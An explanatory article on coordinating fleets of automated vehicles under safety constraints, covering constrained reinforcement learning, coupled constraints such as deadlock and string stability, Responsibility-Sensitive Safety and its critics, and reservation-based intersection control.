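# Cooperative fleets of self-driving cars under safety constraints: coordination, planning and learning

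## What is a constrained cooperative fleet?

A constrained cooperative fleet is a group of vehicles that must stay within set limits while working towards a common goal. The operator of a driverless taxi service, for example, wants short waits for passengers and little empty driving, but the cars must not collide, and there must not be more cars at a charging site than bays. In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) give automated cars crossing a city, robots on a joint task and a town's traffic-light controllers as examples of such teams.

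Some constraints, such as a speed limit, apply to each car separately. Others are coupled constraints, which means that whether they are met depends on the actions of more than one car. For example, whether a charging bay is free depends on where the other cars went, and a car can safely enter a gap in traffic only if no other car takes it.

Researchers approach the problem through control theory and reinforcement learning. In control theory, they model how a vehicle moves and derive guarantees from the model. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from data by trying actions, receiving a numerical score and adjusting its behaviour to raise the score. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that control theory gives guarantees under known operating conditions, that reinforcement learning adapts better to new ones, and that a safe learning system probably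 needs both.

### Two cars at a merge

In a simple example, two driverless cars approach a junction, A on a main road and B on a ramp that joins it. The junction has room for one car at a time, and every second each car either goes or holds back. Each car is an agent, or decision-maker. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, here the positions and speeds of both cars. An action is what one agent does in one second. A policy is a rule that sets an agent's action, or the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. "Hold back if the other car is less than two seconds from the junction" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss.

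The agents have two running scores. The reward is the score they try to maximize. Here it is minus one for every second before both cars are through, so a higher total means a quicker merge. The cost is a separate score for harm, here one for every second the cars are closer together than a safe distance. A cost is arithmetically a negative reward, but it has its own name because designers treat it differently.

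Research models have the same parts in more detail. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) studies on-ramp merging where automated cars share the road with human drivers. The state holds every vehicle's position and velocity, both along the road and across it. An automated car has five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It observes itself and up to four of the nearest vehicles within 150 metres, so it sees only part of the true state (partial observability). The reward combines a collision penalty with terms for speed, following distance and late merging. The cost combines collisions with a term that grows as the time to collision shrinks. For example, a 20-metre gap that closes at 5 metres per second leaves four seconds, so the term is a quarter before weighting. When two seconds remain, it is a half.

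### Targets, limits and penalties

A target is a quantity that the designer will trade for others. For example, a slightly slower trip may be worth it if it saves enough energy. A constraint is a limit, and any plan that breaks it is rejected, however well it scores otherwise. In *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), each car's controller minimises a combination of travel time and energy, under the constraint that the car always keeps at least a safe following distance, which grows with speed.

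Subtracting a fixed weight times the cost from the reward is simpler than imposing a constraint, but it can miss the best policy, as the merge example shows. Suppose that if car B waits for a full gap, both cars get through in 12 seconds and never come too close. If it squeezes in, they take 8 seconds and are too close for 2 of them. The operator allows an average of half a second of closeness per merge. The best policy under that limit is to squeeze in at one merge in four, which gives an average travel time of 11 seconds and exactly half a second of closeness.

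No fixed penalty on closeness is equivalent to the half-second limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty of *w* for each second of closeness, squeezing in saves 4 seconds and incurs a penalty of 2*w*. If *w* is below 2, the best policy squeezes in every time and averages four times the permitted closeness. If *w* is above 2, it never squeezes in and uses none of the allowance. If *w* is exactly 2, the two manoeuvres tie, and squeezing in at one merge in four scores no better than any other mixture of them.

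*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example of this. An agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time at each of the first two, and otherwise as much time as possible at the third. From the third place it must move to one of the first two, and from either of those it can stay or return to the third. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the task. If the agent instead maximises a fixed weighted sum of the time spent at each place, either a different division of time is optimal or all policies tie.

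Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add two practical complaints about fixed penalties in deep learning. The first is that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, so engineers find a usable one by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In the paper's example, which concerns the share of a neural network's parameters set to zero, the search takes seven runs, while a method that works with the limit directly can manage in one. The second complaint is about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement as much as raising a stated limit, which is a visible decision. This seems more important for vehicles, since a regulator or a passenger can check a stated limit but can't do much with a weight. Ramirez and colleagues do not want constraints everywhere. A penalty may suit a preference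 better, and a limit that holds on training data can still fail on new data.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write down "as much reward as possible within a limit on cost" is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit *d*:

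$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *r* is the reward and *c* is the cost. E is the average over everything random, namely the traffic, the cars' own random choices and the starting positions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and Teng and colleagues give each automated car its own limit.

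With a single decision-maker and a finite number of states, this problem is well understood. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the main results to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. If some policy meets the limits, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomise. In the merge example, the best policy under the limit is a one-in-four mixture of "always wait" and "always squeeze in", rather than either one alone. Altman's approach also turns the problem into a linear programme, which computers can solve reliably. Instead of searching over policies, one searches over the discounted share of time that the system spends in each state taking each action. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of those shares.

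The level of safety the formula provides depends on what the cost *c* measures. CARGO uses one budget for a weighted sum of collisions and near approaches, so a policy can in principle have a few more collisions if it has fewer near approaches. Setting a separate limit on collisions would require a separate cost.

### Three readings of "must respect"

The formula limits an average, which is only one of the things people mean when they say a car must respect a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven formulations from the literature in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the argument about fleets concerns three of them: the limit holds on average, over a whole trip with high probability, or at every step without exception.

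The table applies the three to two policies for the merge. The first, described above, squeezes in at one merge in four. The second nearly always waits, but at one merge in 200 it tucks in too close behind the other car and stays there for 40 seconds. The table leaves out discounting because a merge is short.

| Reading | Condition | Squeeze in at one merge in four | Follow too closely for 40 s at one merge in 200 |
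|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Mean closeness at most 0.5 s per merge | Holds (0.5 s) | Holds (0.2 s) |
| With high probability | At least 99% of merges free of any closeness | Fails (75%) | Holds (99.5%) |
| At every step | No closeness at any second of any merge | Fails | Fails |

A fleet that performs 10,000 merges a day under the first policy brings cars too close 2,500 times a day and still complies with its average limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by this kind of average and states that it does not guarantee a cost within the limit on every run. A policy can also satisfy the high-probability reading and break the average limit. If the second policy's rare fault lasted two minutes instead of 40 seconds, the mean time spent too close would rise to 0.6 seconds per merge, which is over the average limit, while 99.5% of merges would still be clean.

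The two readings do have a one-way connection, which Wachi and colleagues use. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violating steps:

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}]$$

An engineer who wants 99% of merges clean can therefore guarantee this by limiting average closeness to 0.01 seconds. That limit is stricter than necessary, because it also rules out the second policy, which meets the 99% requirement with an average of 0.2. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Discounting weakens even this one-way connection. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted cost, so the discounted total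 can be small even when the chance of a crash late in the trip is larger.

"With high probability" is ambiguous in two further ways. First, the probability can cover different periods. Brunke and colleagues state it for each step separately, while Mestres and colleagues state it for the whole run. A car that is safe with probability 99.9% in each second would, if the seconds were independent, complete a 100-second manoeuvre safely only about 90% of the time. Second, the randomness can come from different sources. The high-probability theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* refers to randomness during learning. It guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the method selects keeps its *average* cost within the limit, but individual trips can still exceed it.

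A constraint can also fall between a limit on the average and an absolute ban. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) allow a fixed amount of damage in each run and require, with certainty, that no run exceeds it. In their smallest example, one action earns reward and does one unit of damage, and the other ends the run. The best policy takes the damaging action until the allowance is gone and then stops, so it has to keep count of the damage so far. A policy that uses only the current state can do no better than stop at once. If the allowance is zero, the constraint becomes a ban on any damage.

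Whether a limit should be hard or soft depends on what happens when it is violated. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, with collisions in autonomous driving as its first example. It accepts soft limits for preferences and for lapses that a system can recover from, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. But hard limits require an accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and they make driving more conservative. A fleet will probably need both kinds, such as a minimum distance between cars at every step and a limit on passengers' average waiting time.

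### Policies for several cars at once

A joint policy covers all agents together by assigning a probability to each combination of their actions. These actions can be correlated. For example, cars A and B can share one coin toss, with A going through on heads and B on tails, so that they never go at the same time.

A product policy is a joint policy in which each agent randomises independently of the others. Its probabilities multiply:

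$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$$

If A and B each toss their own coin, both go a quarter of the time, although each car's individual behavior is the same as under the common toss. The common coin is a form of shared randomness, a random signal that all agents see. Khan and Subramanian explicitly exclude shared randomness from their model, and Teng and colleagues also have each car draw its action independently, given its own observations.

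A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, sets the penalty for breaking a constraint, so that the agents can maximise *r* − λ*c* as if there were no constraint. At the merge, the right value of λ is 2, because each extra second of permitted closeness would save two seconds of travel.

At any one moment, the multiplier is the same as the penalty weight *w* from before, but an algorithm adjusts it, raising it while the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Theory supports this method for a single agent. For teams confined to product policies, however, *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that the optimum computed with multipliers can be better than anything the team can achieve. This difference is called the duality gap.

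### Teams and rivals, central and local control

A fleet is cooperative when its agents share one reward. In CARGO, the team's reward is the sum of the rewards of all the automated cars, so a car that gives way loses a little of its own reward but can still raise the total. Competing drivers have separate rewards, and a driver who gains from going first has a reason to keep going in the expectation that the other will yield. Two taxi companies at the same junction are closer to rivals than to a team, even if each runs its own cars cooperatively. Human drivers don't fit neatly into either category. Teng and colleagues treat them as part of the environment. Their cars appear in the state and affect what happens next, but the drivers are not modeled as agents that make decisions.

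Cars that share a goal can be controlled centrally or can each make their own decisions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes central control as one controller receiving the observations of all agents and choosing an action for each. At the merge, this would be a roadside computer that tells A to go and B to hold back. Under decentralised control, each car has its own policy and applies it to its own history of observations and actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls a problem cooperative because the agents share a reward, and its execution decentralised because each agent acts on its local view.

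Central control would make the common coin toss easy, but it needs a fast connection that is always available. Khan and Subramanian attribute the differences in what vehicles in such teams know to limited bandwidth and communication delays. A widespread compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn with access to everyone's data and then act on their own observations. CARGO, for example, uses the joint history of all the automated cars during training to estimate which car influences which. On deployment it drops this estimation, and each car runs its own policy.

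## Why can cars that are each safe alone be unsafe together?

A car can pass every safety check that concerns it alone and still crash, because some safety constraints are coupled, meaning they limit what several cars do in combination. Cars can violate a coupled constraint even when each has good sensors, good brakes and a rule that looks sensible. Kushwaha and colleagues count this coupling among the extra difficulties of safe learning with several agents.

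### Two cars head-on

Suppose two cars meet head-on in a single lane, each travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and able to brake at 6 m/s². A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 18.75 m here. If the gap is 25 m and each car's software treats the other car as a fixed obstacle, each calculates that it will stop with 6.25 m to spare. But both cars are moving, so together they need 37.5 m. Even if both brake fully at once, they collide after travelling 12.5 m each, while each is still moving at about 8.7 m/s.

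With *D* for the gap and *b* for the braking rate, each car checks only its own stopping distance, while the real constraint is on the sum:

$$\frac{v_A^2}{2b}+\frac{v_B^2}{2b}\ \le\ D$$

Each car's calculation would be correct if the other car were parked. The mistake is in what each car assumes about the other, so neither can correct it by measuring its own speed or brakes more accurately.

Real cars also need time to react. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a safe distance for this case that adds the two stopping distances and allows for a response time, during which each car may still be speeding up. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the safe distance for the two cars rises from 37.5 m to about 58 m.

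### Four cars that all give way

Making every car more careful does not always help, because it can cause a deadlock, in which every car waits for another and none moves. Suppose four cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, one from each side, and all follow the rule "give way to the car on your right". The car from the south waits for the car from the east, which waits for the car from the north, which waits for the car from the west, which waits for the car from the south. The cars are safe, but none can cross without breaking the rule.

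The same rule works with three cars because one of them has nobody on its right. That car goes first, which frees the next. An engineer who tested the rule with only two or three cars would miss the fault.

The four cars are in identical positions, so if they all use the same deterministic rule, they will all wait or all go. Something has to distinguish them, such as a priority order or chance. Suppose each car independently starts with probability one in four every second. Exactly one car starts in 42% of seconds, and none starts in 32%. In the remaining 26%, two or more start and may have to stop again. Shared randomness, such as a common draw that selects one car, avoids both problems. The next section explains how planning algorithms can also prevent such conflicts in advance.

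A limit on collisions can't rule out deadlock, since four stationary cars never collide. Something else has to require progress, and in the merge example from the previous section, the reward does this by penalising delay. Deadlock is also a practical problem, and a later section covers robotaxis that have stalled on public roads.

### Amplification along a line

In a line of cars, a small fault in how each car follows the one ahead can build up. Suppose each follower brakes 10% harder than the car ahead. A test with two cars would show only that 10% difference, but in a longer line the tenth follower would brake 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as hard as the lead car. If the lead car brakes gently at 2 m/s², the tenth follower brakes at 5.2 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 3 m/s², the eighth follower would have to brake at 6.4 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² limit of the cars in these examples.

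Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) traces the idea to Chu's early work on decentralised control. Darbha and Hedrick later formalised it for platoons, which are closely spaced lines of automated vehicles. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) distinguishes string stability from internal stability, which means that each vehicle settles at its intended distance and speed. The cars in the example could all eventually settle and still amplify every disturbance that passes down the line.

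*A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) describes two versions of the definition. The strong version compares each vehicle with the one directly ahead, and the weak version compares vehicles with the leader. The weak version can allow a disturbance to grow somewhat between neighbours near the front if it has died down further back.

*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) cites tests on real vehicles in which some production adaptive cruise control systems, which keep a set distance from the car ahead, amplified speed changes. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) also cites such experiments. A common remedy is for cars to share data by radio, so that the tenth follower can respond to the lead car's actual speed change as well as to the ninth follower's exaggerated one.

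Some designers accept a degree of amplification. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over strict string stability, for short platoons that pull away from traffic lights behind a human driver. It measures how much the demanded acceleration grows from car to car, which determines how long a platoon can be before a car reaches its physical limits. Accepting some amplification seems reasonable for a short platoon with a known maximum length, but would not suit a line that other cars can join at the back.

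String stability does not guarantee that cars avoid collisions, as *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints* points out. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 15 m/s with 3 m gaps. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s², and every follower starts braking at the same instant, but 10% more gently than the car ahead. The disturbance shrinks along the line, as string stability requires. But cars that brake more gently need more distance to stop. The fifth follower needs 3.2 m more than the fourth, which is more than the gap between them, so the two collide.

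### Dividing the duty to keep apart

In the head-on example, any pair of speeds is safe if the two stopping distances add up to no more than 25 m, so the cars must divide 25 m of road between them. The table shows four ways they might do it.

| What the cars do | Car A's share | Car B's share | Highest speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 12.5 m | 12.5 m | 12.2 and 12.2 m/s | Safe, whole gap used |
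| B gives way | 18.75 m | 6.25 m | 15 and 8.7 m/s | Safe, whole gap used |
| Each expects the other to give way | 18.75 m | 18.75 m | 15 and 15 m/s | 12.5 m short, collision |
| Both give way | 6.25 m | 6.25 m | 8.7 and 8.7 m/s | Safe, 12.5 m unused |

When the cars' shares do not match, the result can be too little caution, which causes a crash, or too much, which wastes time. In this example, too much caution leads to a speed of 8.7 m/s when 12.2 m/s would have been safe for both cars.

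Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, give a general condition for shares that do match. Each car starts from an equal share of the duty and adds an adjustment γ, which is positive if the car takes on more than its equal share and negative if it takes on less. For the two cars here, the condition becomes:

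$$\frac{v_i^2}{2b}\ \le\ \frac{D}{2}-\gamma_i\quad\text{for each car } i,\qquad \gamma_A+\gamma_B\ \ge\ 0$$

When B gives way, γ is 6.25 for B and −6.25 for A, so the sum is zero. When each expects the other to give way, the sum is −12.5, a shortfall of 12.5 metres. Cosner and colleagues apply the condition to the rate at which a safety margin may shrink (a control barrier function, explained in a later section) rather than to stopping distances, but the addition works the same way. They prove that if every car meets its own condition and the adjustments sum to at least zero, the group stays safe. A car then doesn't need to know in advance what the others will do, as long as they all keep to their shares.

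A car could instead plan for the worst that anyone else might do. Cosner and colleagues agree that this gives strong guarantees, but object that it makes cars overcautious or leaves them with no feasible plan. In the head-on case, even a stationary car is unsafe if the other driver might keep coming.

The condition does not determine who should give way. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure an agent's responsibility by how far it is willing to depart from what it would otherwise have done. ORCA, a popular collision-avoidance method, originally split responsibility equally, and a later variant chooses the split to keep agents close to their preferred speeds. Remy et al. object that the variant's split reflects the agents' convenience, which may not match social norms. For example, people expect drivers to yield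 to the car in front.

Both teams therefore estimate the shares from recorded interactions between people. This is difficult because, as Cosner and colleagues note, a recording alone doesn't show whether a driver slowed down to avoid a crash or just wanted to go slower. A fleet operator can assign shares to its own cars but not to human drivers, so the fleet's cars need a convention that people already follow.

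### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a published convention of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They turned the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules. A driver must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, must be careful where visibility is poor, and must avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to a contract, because each driver must keep them and may assume that everyone else does.

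RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but the car can still be involved in one. On a busy motorway, it cannot stop other cars from driving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked.

For one car following another, the smallest safe distance is:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

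Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow, at *b*max. The rear car speeds up at *a*accel for the whole response time, which gives the first two terms, and then brakes at only *b*min, which gives the third. The last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

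Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the safe distance is then about 21 m. If the rear car could count on braking at 8 m/s² too, the safe distance would be less than 6 m. Most of the gap allows for the possibility that the rear car brakes much less strongly than the car ahead. A fleet of identical, well-maintained cars could therefore justify much shorter gaps between its members, at least on a uniform road surface.

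When the distance stops being safe, RSS prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may move in any way that keeps its acceleration within *a*accel. After that it must brake at *b*min or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. The only requirement for the front car is that it not brake harder than *b*max.

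The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction over time. A car that obeys the rules sets off only when the distance is safe, and no collision can happen while the distance stays safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response returns the car to a safe distance or stops it without contact, and the same argument then applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the rules.

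The rules also keep the computation small. A car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other car and obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on the exact wording of the duties. If the front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another. The cars would then have to work out their responses jointly.

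RSS addresses most of the problems described above. When two cars meet head-on, it counts both stopping distances and requires the car on the wrong side to brake harder. When one car follows another, the follower has most of the responsibility. In a line of cars, a follower at the safe distance never has to brake harder than *b*min, so no car is forced to amplify the braking ahead of it, although it may still do so.

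Deadlock remains possible, because four cars that wait for ever at a crossing satisfy the no-collision theorem. On unstructured ground such as a car park, RSS lets two stopped cars drive away from each other, but this doesn't help cars whose paths cross. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an extension, goal-aware RSS, whose rules guarantee that a manoeuvre is safe and reaches its goal. Its case study is a car that pulls over at a chosen stopping place. Preventing deadlock among cars that wait for one another in a circle would need a guarantee about the whole group.

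### What the no-collision claim assumes

The theorem holds only if the front car never brakes harder than *b*max, the rear car can always brake at *b*min, and the response time is never longer than ρ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher *b*max covers more real cars but makes driving more defensive. If *b*max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the 21 m gap in the example becomes 35 m. The researchers argue that regulators should set these values.

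IEEE, the engineering association, has done part of this work with IEEE 2846, a standard on what safety models for automated driving may assume about other road users. IEEE (2026) reports that in April 2025 its working group published a guide to applying the standard, and in May 2026 an amendment that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user. The group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber.

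The response time can also change during a trip. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send some of their computing to a remote server, which saves energy but adds a radio delay. With Hasuo's values, a delay that doubles the response time to 0.6 seconds raises the safe distance at 15 m/s from 21 m to 28 m. Dehler and colleagues allow remote computing only while the gap is safe for the longer response time. If the gap is too short for remote computing but still leaves time to switch back, the car enters a "guarded" state and gets its own computer ready to take over. In this example, a car with a 25 m gap would be in the guarded state if switching took 0.05 seconds. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car.

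The theorem also assumes that the car knows where everyone is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be guaranteed to follow even the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, and propose independent sensing systems that can each detect the same object. Their argument for this is statistical, so the guarantee for a car on the road is limited by the reliability of its sensing.

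### Criticisms and replies

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case in which the RSS distance formula allows a collision. Intel funded the research and employed one of the three, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to work. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but if the rear car has better brakes, they can collide before they stop. Ignoring response time, suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 8.3 m, but with a 9 m gap the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds, because the rear car needs at least 10 m to slow to the front car's speed without hitting it.

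The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum braking, an assumption Hasuo calls crucial. The formula is therefore correct under its stated conditions, but an engineer who enters measured values for a sports car behind a lorry could get a wrong answer. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected version.

Koopman and colleagues' larger objection is that nobody knows the braking values. Friction depends on the tyres, the water or ice under them, the slope and the curve, and it can change in the middle of a stop. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate safe distances from 1.4 m, where the front car can hardly brake and the rear car brakes very well, to 727 m, where the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A fleet that always kept the longest distance would be useless on a dry summer day. The researchers propose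 dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and proving safety within each. This makes ordinary driving practical, but the car must identify which region it is in, and they accept that this will sometimes be uncertain.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, citing studies of recorded driving in which values that match average human behaviour were too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. It proposes using a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety margins to the scene. This has the same weakness as choosing a region, because the margins would depend on the model interpreting the scene correctly.

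Another complaint is that RSS slows traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative, and *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies them to air taxis, notes that RSS guarantees nothing about traffic flow. Mobileye argues in *Vision Zero* (2019) that RSS should allow agile driving and need not reduce the number of cars a road can carry. The effect on road capacity will depend heavily on the parameter values chosen. At 30 m/s, Hasuo's example values give a gap of 70 m, or 2.3 seconds, which is longer than the two-second rule of thumb.

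Some critics have found the rules too informal or too narrow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that nobody had stated them in a formal logic, so their consequences could not be derived. Later work has answered much of this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that the rules for one car following another prevent collisions, and *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extended formal verification to junctions. But each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo admits that there are a huge number of them. For now, he proposes letting an ordinary, more complex controller drive and switching to the RSS response only when the car is about to lose its safe distance. This protects the car in scenarios that have a rule and leaves it no worse off in the others.

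Using the rules to assign blame is harder to defend. Under RSS, a driver who failed to make the proper response is responsible for the crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a car may help other road users by departing from the proper response. The fifth rule partly answers this objection by requiring evasive manoeuvres, but only those that comply with the basic proper response.

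Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a gap in their own rules. A car is following another at a safe distance when the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and they conclude that it is unclear whether that car can be blamed.

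## How are collision-free movements planned for many cars?

Given the position of every car and how each can move, software can calculate collision-free movements without learning from data. In the head-on example of the previous section, each car had to predict what the other would do. A planner makes this unnecessary by scheduling in advance which car may use which piece of road, and when.

### Reserving space at a junction

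Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a junction without traffic lights, where automated cars book their crossing by radio. A computer at the junction, the intersection manager, divides the area into a square grid of tiles and records which car has which tile at each moment. A booking has five steps:

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction it will take.
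2. The manager simulates the crossing in small time steps, with the car accelerating as hard as it can, and notes every tile that the car and a safety buffer would cover.
3. If another car already has one of those tiles at the same time, the manager repeats the simulation at constant speed.
4. If either simulation is free of conflicts, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which fixes the car's acceleration inside the junction. Otherwise it rejects the request.
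5. After a rejection, the car slows down and sends a new request within about half a second. It may not enter without a confirmation.

For example, suppose car A has reserved the centre tile from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds on the manager's clock, and car B's simulated path would occupy it from 10.3 to 10.7. The manager rejects B's request. B then slows slightly and asks to cross half a second later, occupying the tile from 10.8 to 11.2. The manager confirms this request, so neither car has to stop.

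No two cars have the same tile reserved at the same time, so cars that keep to their reservations can't collide in the junction. A lost message delays a car but doesn't cause a crash, because a car whose request or confirmation goes missing has no permission to enter and tries again.

The guarantee that every car eventually crosses is weaker. In an early version, cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction. A car that had slowed while waiting for a reservation therefore occupied its tiles for longer, which made the next car slow down too, and in heavy traffic the junction deadlocked. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate as they cross. They also found that cars further back in a queue could reserve tiles that the front car needed. The manager now estimates each car's distance from the junction and gives priority to the nearest in each lane, which makes such blocking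 much less likely but still possible.

The manager runs at most two simulations per request, so its total work grows in proportion to the number of requests. Its work also grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side of the grid. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management (2020)* describes alternatives to tiles. The simplest admits one vehicle at a time to the whole junction. Another reserves only the points where paths cross, which makes full use of the space.

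### Reservations against traffic lights

Dresner and Stone compared reservations with traffic lights in simulation. At a crossing with one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 25 m/s, they tested lights with periods of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. When about one car arrived per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all three lights. Reservations on a two-by-two grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. In a more detailed simulation, with three lanes in each direction and some cars turning, the average delay was at most 0.35 seconds.

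These results are for fully automated traffic. Human drivers can't follow a reservation to a fraction of a second, so they need a green light, and the manager has to keep clear every tile they might use. When half the simulated drivers were human, the human drivers' delays were no worse than at ordinary lights, but the overall improvement was small. When only 5% were human, a different pattern of lights cut the average delay sharply, but human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights when traffic was sparse.

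*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) gives theoretical and realistic examples in which traffic signals do better than reservations, even with full automation. One possible reason is that serving cars strictly in order of request wastes time on switching between roads. Suppose cars from the same road can cross one second apart, but cars from different roads must cross two seconds apart. If cars arrive alternately from the two roads and cross in that order, 30 get through per minute. If the junction lets them through in groups of ten, each group takes 11 seconds, and about 55 get through per minute. Dresner and Stone's simulated junction avoids most of this loss because its buffers between crossing cars are very small.

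Small buffers make a breakdown more dangerous. Dresner and Stone simulated a car stopping suddenly in the middle of a busy junction and counted how many cars crashed over the next minute. The table gives the average number, including the stopped car, when all traffic was automated.

| Response to the breakdown | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
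| Manager also sends a stop signal, which every car receives | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The two lower rows assume the manager is notified of the breakdown immediately. If the notice arrives five seconds late, the stop signal gives almost no benefit. The no-collision guarantee therefore applies only when cars follow their reservations, and a junction also needs a fast way to detect a car that doesn't.

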